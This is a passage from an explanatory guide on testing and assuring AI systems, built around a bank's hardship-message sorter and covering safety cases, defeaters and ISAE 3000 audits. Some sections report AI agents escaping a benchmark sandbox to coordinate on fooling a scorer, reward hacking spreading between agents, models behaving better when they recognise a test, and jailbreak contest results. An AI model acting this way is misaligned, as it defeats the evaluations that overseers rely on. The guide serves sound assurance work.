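So far each message has counted as a separate trial. Suppose the 2,995 messages came from about 300 customers, each of whom wrote ten times in much the same words. If the sorter gets each customer's ten messages either all right or all wrong, the test contains only about 300 separate trials, which support an error limit of about 1 in 100. The bank would need about 30,000 such messages to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

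A language model may answer the same input differently on different runs, as *AI Assurance* points out, so repeats are useful for checking how stable the sorter is. But running one customer's message ten times is no substitute for testing messages from ten customers.

In the worst case, testing more messages adds no evidence. Suppose staff built the test set by searching the archive for the word "hardship", which few customers in difficulty use, and the sorter has learned to spot that word. It would pass a test of 300,000 such messages as easily as one of 3,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) sets out the mathematics of this situation. Further testing can be futile unless the assessor has other evidence that rules out the pessimistic explanations for a clean record. At the bank, that evidence would include a description of how staff chose the messages.

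Test runs can also lose their independence when AI agents communicate with each other. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately posted over 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, where they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, so their runs cannot sensibly be counted as 1,200 independent trials.

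Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how far reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check, spreads among agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and labelling that cheat as having failed review did little to prevent this. If the bank replaced its sorter with a team of agents that shared notes, testing each agent alone could greatly underestimate the team's miss rate.

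### Misses that nobody notices

A message that is hard for the sorter is often hard for people too. For example, a customer might mention a rent increase and then ask about a direct debit. If the person labelling the message also takes it for a routine query, the miss isn't counted. If staff overlook half of the sorter's misses in this way, a sorter at the limit would appear to miss only 1 in 2,000, and the bank would need 5,990 messages without a recorded miss, twice as many as before.

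Labelling errors can also make the sorter look worse than it is. If staff wrongly mark 5 in every 1,000 test messages as hardship, and the sorter correctly leaves those out of the hardship queue, the test will show about 15 false misses. With a limit this low, a second person has to check every apparent miss before it counts.

The bank could have another language model do the labelling and save most of the 2,500 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and compared its results with cases that people had found by hand. Because the monitor could still miss some cheating, AISI treats its results as lower bounds. The US standards agency, NIST, had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported. It still describes its figures as what its tool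 detected, not as absolute rates, because reviewing flagged cases doesn't find the ones the tool missed.

A bank that knows how often its grader overlooks a miss can allow for it. Suppose the team plants 50 misrouted hardship messages and the grader finds 45, or 90%. With a sample this small, the true share could be as low as 80% at 95% confidence. If the bank assumes 80%, the number of clean messages it needs rises from 2,995 to about 3,740.

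*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses planted cases to test coding agents. Because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, the benchmark's tasks contain built-in ways to cheat that software can detect. In the bank's test, an invented miss is probably easier to spot than one that everybody overlooked, so the 45 out of 50 may overstate how often real misses would be caught.

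### Tests that differ from real use

Twelve of the sorter's 20 misses in the year were messages written through a translation app. A test set without such messages would give a miss rate of about 1 in 2,900, when the real rate is 1 in 1,200. If the share of translated messages doubled from 2.5% to 5%, the miss rate would rise to 1.3 in 1,000 and exceed the limit, even with no change to the sorter.

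Littlewood and Strigini (1993) state in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that test data can support a prediction only if the test inputs are statistically representative of the inputs in operation. They add that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody at the time knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. A sorter that did well at a rural savings bank may do worse at a bank with many recent immigrants, and there is still no general factor for converting the first bank's figure into one for the second.

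A test can also contain clues that real work lacks. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information it would not have in the realistic setting. The bank could introduce such clues by accident. When staff reroute a message by hand, the archive might add a note such as "moved to hardship team". If the data team forgot to remove these notes, the sorter could score perfectly by reading them.

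Leading models can sometimes recognise a test, which is harder to correct for. If an agent cheats in 1 of 20 real jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers would see cheating in 1 run out of 200. That is a tenth of the true rate, and more runs would not correct the error. A sorter has less scope than an agent to behave differently when tested, but archived messages with every name replaced by "Customer A" don't look like a live inbox. The bank can avoid both problems by letting the sorter handle live messages as usual and having staff label a random sample afterwards.

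### A new version

All 2,995 messages have to go through the same version of the sorter. If the team finds a miss at message 1,800, rewrites the model's instructions and continues from 1,801, the first 1,800 results came from the old version and don't count toward the 2,995 needed for the new one. *AI Assurance* warns that a change that improves 90% of cases may make the other 10% worse. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that most statistical models of debugging assumed that fixes work. They argued that the only apparent way to become confident in a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

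A vendor can replace a model before the bank has collected enough live evidence about it. If the vendor does this every month, the bank sees about 2,000 live hardship messages per version. Even if the sorter misses none of them, that supports a limit no tighter than 1.5 misses in 1,000. The bank can test each new version overnight on stored messages, provided nobody has used them to tune it, but it still has to monitor the sorter after release.

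### People who choose their inputs

The sample of ordinary messages can't be used to estimate the miss rate when someone is trying to cause a miss. A random sample from last year won't include the line of hidden text that sends a message to marketing, but a claims firm that earns a fee on each complaint could add that line to its clients' messages.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading AI models, includes results from people trying to break the models. In a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of these succeeded. The rate was 0.3% for the most resistant model and 11.4% for the least resistant. Even a 0.3% rate gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

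But the attempts were clearly not independent. The average participant made more than 1,200 attempts, yet only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who made 200 attempts would have succeeded at least once. Some participants may have given up after a few tries, and others were probably much more skilled. The average over all of them is a poor guide to what one expert can do, so the bank should treat deliberate attacks as a separate risk with its own claim.

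### Failures too rare to find by testing

The bank's limit is modest compared with those in aviation, where the same kind of test would be impossible. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is that low, they would have to test for about three times as long without seeing a failure.

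Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could reach the target sooner by fixing each fault as they found it and projecting the improvement forward. For one experimental program, the failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six recorded stages of debugging. On the same trend, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find common faults early, so later fixes remove ever rarer ones. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

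They also derived a rule for a program that has never failed. An observer who starts with no opinion about the program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 hours without one. The observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of a billion more.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same target. An aircraft's flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so the exception doesn't apply to them. The sorter is closer to the exception, since the bank can test a month's messages in an afternoon. But Butler and Finelli also point out that someone has to determine whether each answer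 is right, which accounts for the bank's 2,500 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can establish, though other writers often credit them with one, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What is feasible depends on the system, the money available and the confidence required. By then, cheaper computers had made much longer tests possible, and the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the method of judging the answers were trustworthy. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than the one at Sizewell B.

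### What other evidence can add

An assessor who can't test for long enough can look for other reasons to trust the system, such as the vendor's record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has worked in all *n* of its past uses, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the vendor has installed its sorter at ten banks and met a limit of 1 in 1,000 at all of them, the chance that it meets the limit at the eleventh is 11 in 12, or about 92%. This estimate is useful, but it depends on the eleventh bank being like the other ten, and few vendors can prove even ten successes.

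The bank could also add a second model and send a message to the specialists if either model flags it. Suppose each model misses 1 in 100 hardship messages. If the misses were independent, both models would miss the same message only 1 time in 10,000. But suppose 1 message in 20 is difficult, and each model misses a fifth of the difficult messages and none of the rest. Each model still misses 1 in 100 overall, but together they miss 1 in 500, twenty times as many as the independent calculation predicts. Experiments found this pattern in software written by separate teams to do the same job. The combined versions were more reliable than a single version, but much less reliable than independence would imply.

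For simple components, proof can replace some testing. A programmer may be able to prove that the code sends every message containing "can't pay" to the specialists. The proof covers the code as the programmer described it, but it doesn't show that the specialists will get messages from customers who lose their jobs and use other words.

A realistic chance that a component has no faults at all also makes each test result count for more. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the "can't pay" rule is perfect and that it fails 1 time in 1,000. After 2,995 passes, the probability that it is perfect rises to 95%, and a perfect rule will never fail, however long it runs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, under cautious assumptions, the answer depends more on this probability the further ahead an assessor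 has to vouch for failure-free running. This argument doesn't help with the main part of the sorter, which is a language model, because nobody could seriously claim that it will never misread a customer.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining several kinds of evidence lets an assessor support a higher level of reliability, but that this level still fell short of the strictest requirements, often by several orders of magnitude. The bank's shortfall is much smaller. It can test its limit directly, and it needs the other evidence mainly to show that the test was fair.

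### Reading a published cheating rate

Suppose the bank now wants an AI agent that can change repayment dates by itself, and sets a tolerance that the agent may cheat in at most 1 job in 1,000. Cheating includes, for example, marking a case as resolved without contacting the customer. Gray Swan publishes what seems to be the right figure, the percentage of test runs in which a model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Faisal reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst result.

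Even the best score, 0.8%, is eight times the bank's limit. But it is an average over 25 equally weighted scenarios, and the bank's work may resemble only one of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would also score 0.8%. The relevant rate would be 20% for a bank whose jobs were like that one scenario, and might be close to zero if they were like the others.

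The scores are also less precise than reporting them to one decimal place implies. According to Faisal, the 25 scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. If that range is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, the bank would need 2,995 independent runs without any cheating.

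A good score also doesn't carry over to other versions and tasks. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), an earlier model in the same series carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two of OpenAI's older models. The institute had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, and another language model simulated the whole setting. This result and the good score can both be right because they concern different versions in different tasks, neither of which involved a bank's customers.

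The tracker is still useful for choosing between models. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to be due to chance, and Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. It also sells private evaluations to those developers, though Faisal notes that it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. The bank could reasonably use the scores to drop the worst models from its shortlist. It would then have to define cheating in its own repayment cases, run the version of the model it chose on a random sample of those cases with the bank's controls in place, and count the cheats its reviewers miss.

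## The argument that connects the evidence to the claim

Suppose the bank's data team runs the longer test, and version 4.2 of the sorter handles 2,995 confirmed hardship messages without a miss. The team files the result with the log of messages that staff rerouted by hand and the minutes of the meeting that approved the launch. A director who reads the file still can't tell whether the claim will hold from January to June. The test result is evidence for the claim only if the test messages resemble the live ones. The reroute log is short, which could mean that the sorter rarely errs or that staff rarely notice its errors. The minutes show that some managers were satisfied, which is not evidence about the miss rate.

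The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written for the people accountable for the safety of British military aircraft, adopts a rule from Tim Kelly, an engineer at the University of York. A safety case needs evidence to support its argument, and it needs the argument to explain the evidence, however much evidence there is. The authority had too often found safety cases that only collected evidence, with no argument linking it to the claim.

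### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is the written argument that supplies those links. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The exact claim is at the top, and below it are sub-claims that together should be enough to establish it. Each sub-claim either splits further or rests directly on evidence. At every step, its authors explain why the lower level supports the upper one and state any assumption the explanation needs. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call such an assumption a side claim and expect the case's authors to back it with evidence like any other claim.

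Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, in one of two notations that date from the 1990s. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim is a "goal" and the reasoning behind a step is a "strategy". The other notation is called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), after its three main parts. A small case also fits in a table. Here is one for the bank's claim that, from January to June, at most 1 hardship message in 1,000 fails to reach the specialists by the end of the next working day:

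| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured miss rate.** Version 4.2 misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 messages like those in the test, at 95% confidence | 2,995 hardship messages in a row without a miss | Staff labelled the messages correctly, and nobody had used them to tune the sorter |
| **Match.** The test messages resemble those that will arrive from January to June | A comparison with a random sample of live messages from the autumn | Customers will write in the new year much as they did in the autumn |
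| **Human fallback.** When the sorter is unsure, staff forward the message in time | The written procedure and the staff rota | Staff have time to follow the procedure |
| **Detection of change.** The bank notices a new model or a new kind of message, and returns to sorting by hand before many misses occur | A drill in which the data team swapped in an older model and an alarm went off the same day | The vendor never alters the model without changing its version number |

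The table includes the human fallback because version 4.2 puts messages in a manual queue whenever its confidence is low. About 1 in 20 hardship messages goes there. The data team counted these as successes because staff are supposed to read the queue and forward the messages by the end of the next working day.

Even if all four sub-claims are true, the top claim follows only if nothing else can keep a message from the specialists. This is another side claim the bank has to check, perhaps by tracing some messages from the app to a specialist's screen. It might find that messages with a photograph attached go to a different system and never reach the sorter. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, meaning that the sub-claims and side claims guarantee the claim above them. If the people writing the case can't yet manage this, they can add a side claim that amounts to "something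 is missing here" and leave it without evidence, so that the gap stays visible.

### One false assumption

In February two of the five people who read the manual queue leave, and 1 in 10 of its hardship messages now arrives late. Since 1 in 20 hardship messages goes through that queue, 5 in every 1,000 are late overall, which is five times the limit. With 2,000 hardship messages a month, about 10 arrive late each month, and the bank uses up its six-month allowance of 12 in a little over five weeks. The claim is now false, although the sorter hasn't changed and its test result still holds. The argument failed because the rota and the procedure showed only what staff were meant to do.

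*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) contains an AI example with a similar weakness. They expand part of a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. One claim in their hypothetical version is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. A successful trial of the emergency procedure supports part of this claim, provided the trial resembled a real emergency. They record a reason to doubt that assumption: evidence that staff would not follow the procedure under pressure.

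### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt some part of a case. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a debt charity's list of 14 clients whose messages in January never reached the specialists. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the fact that the person who labelled the test messages also chose which ones to leave out. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the bank's clean test is evidence about the sorter's underlying miss rate, but a sorter whose rate is within the limit can still exceed its allowance of 12 misses in an unlucky half-year.

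Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, requires the people building an assurance case to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. They first build the positive argument, then look for defeaters and investigate each one. They can show that a doubt is mistaken, or change the system or the argument to remove it. If the doubt stands, or if the investigation is inconclusive, as Barrett and colleagues explain, the claim it attacks loses its support, and so does every claim above it, including the top claim. Somebody has to assess and explicitly accept any minor doubts that remain. The people building the case may rely on the top claim once they have dealt with every doubt they know of and believe that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision.

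The backlog in the bank's manual queue leaves the fallback sub-claim unsupported, so the top claim is unsupported too. The bank could hire two people, or it could send every uncertain message straight to the specialists. The second option would remove the need for this sub-claim but give the specialists many messages unrelated to hardship.

Assurance 2.0 also has a test for weak evidence. Evidence *e* should do more than fit the claim *c*. It should be much likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

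(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the bank's evidence is that the specialists reported nothing unusual last month. If the sorter is within its limit, the chance of a quiet month is 95%. If it isn't, the chance is still 90%, because the specialists never see the messages that fail to reach them. The measure is 0.05 divided by 1.85, or about 0.03, so the quiet month is very weak evidence. A director who already trusted the sorter might still have found it reassuring. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these chances, and think that rating them low, medium or high is enough to show when evidence is this weak.

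In their worked example, the evidence for a system's reliability is that it passed a certain number of tests. An unreliable system would eventually pass that many too, if nobody counted its failures. They therefore reword the claim to require that number of consecutive successes and no other failures. The bank needs the same wording, because 2,995 clean messages would be weak evidence if the team had set aside two misses as odd cases.

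According to Zhao, Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend in their recent work on AI that as little of the assurance case as possible should rest on the AI component, which is hard to explain, and more of it on simpler parts around that component, such as monitors and independent safeguards. The bank's manual queue is a safeguard of this kind, and it was the part that failed. Simple safeguards therefore still need to be checked, although they are easier to check than a language model.

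### Putting a probability on the whole case

A board may want a single figure for how likely the top claim is to be true. Bloomfield and Rushby give two ways to calculate one. If every step is deductive and the claims at the bottom are independent, the assessor multiplies the confidence in each. Otherwise the assessor adds up the doubts, which gives a cautious upper limit on doubt about the top claim. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident in each of the bank's four sub-claims and in the side claim that nothing else matters. Multiplying gives 77% confidence in the top claim. Adding the five doubts of 5% gives at most 25% doubt, or at least 75% confidence. To reach 95% overall, the assessor would have to be about 99% sure of each claim.

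Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied both methods to a fragment of the cyberattack case. The fragment had only seven components, yet 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each. They doubt that anyone could be that sure of claims about future events, and a full case would have many more components. Several separate arguments for the same claim might ease the problem.

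The calculation is useful for finding the weakest part of a case. If a second assessor is 99% sure of everything except the fallback, and 80% sure of that, the overall figure is again 77%, so a board that saw only that figure could not tell the two assessments apart. But this time the bank knows what to do, because fixing the manual queue would raise the figure to 95%.

There are also good reasons to distrust the figure itself. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study by Graydon and Holloway of 12 proposals for quantifying confidence in assurance cases. By altering the proposals' own examples, Graydon and Holloway showed that every proposal could produce implausible results. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby expect their own method to do better because they apply it only to cases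 that reviewers have already judged sound. But they concede that its absolute values mean little, and recommend it for comparing arguments and directing effort. By 2024 they were arguing that no single measurement can capture confidence, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) restates that position.

Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs less subjective by having language models play a panel of experts. The models estimated, for example, a 71% chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring. Over ten runs, the estimates for the eight doubts assessed had standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but the same models could easily make the same mistake in every run.

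A cruder approach is to count doubts, or "defeaters". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that compares the number of defeaters resolved with the number raised. A bank that had resolved nine out of ten would score well even if the tenth concerned the manual queue. It could also raise its score by inventing doubts that are easy to dismiss, such as a meteor hitting the data centre. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes a form on which the people writing the case record why they raised or dismissed each doubt, and how badly it could damage the argument. A reviewer can then challenge a dismissal, which a count alone doesn't allow.

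### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, completed by 2005. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss (executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

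Fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and met a hot pipe. The Military Aviation Authority lists errors in the safety case's account of that part of the aircraft. The safety case described a fire detection and suppression system there, but neither existed. It stated that crews used the hot pipe only when starting the engines, although the pipe was in routine use throughout flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours, but by 2006 operational aircraft were leaking about once a fortnight. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have corrected much of this, but they had no part in writing the document, and few of them knew it existed.

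Haddon-Cave traced these errors to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The authors thought they were writing down what everybody already knew. BAE Systems, which did the first two phases of the work, left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and the hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

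Looking back on the inquiry in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) called such cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers argue that a system is safe when they should ask what might make it unsafe. He had a similar worry about GSN, because a diagram's top goal is that the system is safe and its writers may work backwards from that answer. He also thought a chart several yards long gives "a false comfort in complexity".

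In a 2011 paper, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, extended the criticism to safety cases in general. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She argued that safety engineers add value by trying to show that the system is unsafe. In a review on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, Wilkinson replied that the paper gives too much space to Nimrod and doesn't establish that safety cases fail as a tool for regulators. *Safety Cases*, a survey of the research, rejects some of Leveson's criticisms but accepts the one about confirmation bias as credible.

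Wilkinson is right that one disaster can't show how often safety cases fail, but the concern about bias doesn't depend on Nimrod. The bank's data team wants the sorter to launch, and after a year without complaints the team could easily come to believe the sorter is safe.

### Cases written to be refuted

One remedy is to assign someone to attack the case. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the defence lawyer can be one-sided because the prosecutor is biased in the other direction. They propose that the case's authors look for flaws first, followed by colleagues who did not work on it and then outsiders, with the authors revising the case after each round. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. According to someone involved, the reviewers succeeded partly because they had no strong wish to confirm that the system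 was safe.

The comparison with a trial assumes a prepared prosecutor, and QinetiQ was not prepared. The Military Aviation Authority, again following Kelly, warns that organisations often overlook the need for people who can criticise a safety case, though they recognise the need for people who can write one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a task that is harder to fake, in which a separate team writes a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. At the bank, this team would have to argue that more than 1 hardship message in 1,000 will arrive late. It would need only one strong reason, which anyone who spent a morning with the staff on the manual queue would probably find. However, a team that knows too little about the original case may raise irrelevant objections.

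Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and bringing the work in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also endorsed advice from York to argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe. A bank can write its case in-house and still have outsiders challenge it. The staff who read the manual queue help write the case, and people with no stake in the launch look for flaws in it.

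### A developer's case and its outside review

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It is an inability argument, which tries to show that a model lacks the skills to do the harm, whatever its inclinations. The central claim is that a model that fails a particular set of tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. The evidence comes from 16 tests. Five measure whether a model can get around oversight, and 11 measure how well it reasons about itself and its circumstances. None of the leading models the team tested showed a worrying level of either ability.

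*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to this case from outside, with limited engagement from the developer. The reviewers wanted to learn how useful such a review is and how to do one well. In their view, an outside review checks the reasoning so that people making decisions about a model don't have to rely only on the developer's word.

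An inability argument depends heavily on the inference that a model that fails a test can't do the same thing in real use. The checklist that Barrett and colleagues drew up for the cyberattack case lists two doubts that also apply here. The test task may have been harder than the real one, in which case failing it proves little, or the testers may not have got the model to show its full ability. A reviewer can raise either doubt from the published case alone, but would probably need the test transcripts and permission to rerun the tests to settle it. The scores from 2025 also can't support a claim about the much stronger models of late 2026.

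## The independent conclusion and how much confidence it carries

The bank now has a precise claim, a clean test of 2,995 hardship messages and an argument that connects them. The people who produced all three want the sorter to launch, so the board hires an outside firm to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The firm follows the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISAE 3000, an accounting profession standard for assurance work.

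### Five roles

| Role | Task | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the system | The head of customer service |
| Measurer or evaluator | Measures the system against the criteria | The data team |
| Engaging party | Hires the assessor | The board's risk committee |
| Practitioner, or assessor | Weighs the evidence and gives a conclusion | The outside firm |
| Intended users | Rely on the conclusion | The board, and perhaps APRA |

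One party can fill several roles. The responsible party often takes the measurements and hires the assessor, which is a reason to ask who pays. But ISAE 3000 requires at least a responsible party, an assessor and intended users. If the head of customer service hired the firm and was the only reader of its report, the work would not be assurance, because the conclusion has to raise somebody else's confidence.

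Customers whose messages go astray have no role unless the bank gives them one. If many people may read a report, the firm can limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant common interests. The bank could include debt charities among these users and ask them to help define hardship. Under the standard, an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if its users helped choose the criteria.

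The vendor's role is harder to determine. The vendor built the model and knows which version is running, but the bank decided to use that model on messages from people in difficulty. Brown warns that in AI these roles don't always belong to a single organisation, so the bank should decide who holds them before it signs a contract.

### From acceptance to conclusion

Before accepting the work, the firm must check that it is independent and competent. If one of its consultants helped build the test set, the firm would be reviewing its own work, and it would have to remove that threat to its independence or decline. It must also expect to get the evidence it needs. If the bank's terms barred it from the live inbox, and the firm believed it couldn't reach a conclusion as a result, it would have to refuse the job as an assurance engagement unless the law required it to accept.

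The firm also has to decide whether the criteria are suitable. ISAE 3000 lists five characteristics, and the bank's criteria could fail on any of them:

- **Relevance.** Accuracy over all messages would not help the board decide about hardship.
- **Completeness.** The definition might leave out customers who write through a translation app.
- **Reliability.** Two careful people might label the same message differently.
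- **Neutrality.** The bank might exclude messages that "no system could reasonably catch", which would favour the sorter.
- **Understandability.** The board might not realise that a message in the manual queue counts as a success.

The firm can presume that criteria are suitable if they are relevant to the users and were set by law or by a recognised body that follows a transparent process. It can't presume this of a definition the bank wrote for itself. If that definition is unsuitable, asking for a lower level of assurance won't fix it, because criteria that are unsuitable at one level are unsuitable at the other.

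When planning the work, the firm considers how large an error must be to matter to the users, a threshold accountants call materiality. If the data team reports 0.4 misses in 1,000 and the true figure is 0.6, the error wouldn't change the board's decision. If the team reports 0.9 and the true figure is 1.2, the board would launch a sorter that exceeds its limit, even though the error is only slightly larger.

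The firm then gathers evidence. It might label a fresh random sample of live messages, confirm that the "can't pay" rule is on, and spend a morning with the staff who read the manual queue. It also has to consider evidence against the claim, such as a debt charity's list of lost messages, and find out why that evidence conflicts with the clean test. It may use internal audit's work after checking its quality, or hire a machine-learning specialist, but it remains solely responsible for the conclusion. It also asks the bank to confirm in writing that it has handed over all relevant information.

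The firm can reach one of four conclusions:

- **Unmodified.** The reported miss rate is right in all material respects.
- **Qualified.** It is right "except for" something limited, such as messages with photographs, which the firm could not trace.
- **Adverse.** It is materially wrong, for instance because the data team left out messages that arrived late, and the problem is pervasive.
- **Disclaimer.** The firm can't reach a conclusion, perhaps because nobody can establish which version of the model was running.

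Under the standard, missing evidence is not a valid reason to switch to the lower level of assurance, even though the bank may want to.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

At the higher level, reasonable assurance, the firm gives a positive opinion, for example that the data team has stated the miss rate correctly. It has to examine the bank's controls over how that figure is produced and check that they exist. If it plans to rely on the controls, it also has to test whether they work.

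In limited assurance, the lower level, the firm reports whether anything came to its attention that suggests the figure is materially wrong. It may mostly interview staff and look for unusual trends, and it may use quarterly data where the higher level would call for monthly data. Five misses in one week would be more than 1 in 100 of that week's hardship messages but less than 1 in 1,000 of the quarter's, so a quarterly total could hide a bad week. A firm that never visited the manual queue could honestly report that nothing had come to its attention. But if it finds a sign of trouble, it must investigate until it can determine whether the figure is materially wrong.

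Limited assurance covers a wide range. Under ISAE 3000, the lower end is just above a level likely to increase users' confidence by a clearly more than inconsequential amount, and the upper end is just below reasonable assurance. Two firms can therefore use the same words after doing very different amounts of work, so the board needs to read the summary of each firm's work.

Engagements also differ in who takes the measurement. In an attestation engagement, the data team measures the miss rate and the firm checks its figure, while in a direct engagement the firm measures the rate itself. Either kind can provide reasonable or limited assurance. A direct engagement avoids relying on a team that wants the launch, but no second party checks the firm's count. Under attestation, the bank must also measure the sorter properly, since under the standard the assessor's work can't replace the measurer's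 own processes. This duty is a good reason to prefer attestation for a system that will run for years.

### Two limits

The board's tolerance limits how many hardship messages may go astray. A separate limit applies to the chance that the firm approves a claim that is false. Accountants call that chance engagement risk, and the assessor has to reduce it to an acceptable level. The table gives the number of hardship messages that a test needs, without a miss, for different values of the two limits:

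| Harm tolerated | 5% chance of passing a sorter at the limit | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 miss in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 miss in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

A firm could be 99% confident that the sorter misses at most 1 in 100, and the bank could still lose 240 of its 24,000 hardship messages a year. 95% confidence in a limit of 1 in 1,000 would protect far more customers, but a board that hears only "99% confidence" may think it has the stronger result. The same test results can also support different limits at different confidence levels. The bank's 2,995 clean messages support a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, or about 1.5 in 1,000 at 99%.

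The 5% in the table covers only the risk of an unlucky draw of messages, which is one part of the engagement risk. The firm could also be wrong because staff mislabelled the messages or tested a different version. ISAE 3000 divides engagement risk into three parts: the chance that the figure is wrong to begin with (inherent risk), the chance that the bank's own controls don't catch the error (control risk), and the chance that the assessor doesn't catch it either (detection risk).

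Suppose the figure has a 30% chance of being wrong, because hardship is hard to label, and the bank's second reader would overlook such an error half the time. If the firm would miss it one time in five, the chance that it approves a wrong figure is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3%. If it only interviewed staff and missed the error three times in five, the chance would be 9%. The firm directly influences only its own chance of missing the error. In practice it would rarely calculate these probabilities, since the standard treats the risks as a matter of judgement rather than precise measurement. "Reasonable assurance" therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed percentage, and the board should ask the firm what could still make its conclusion wrong.

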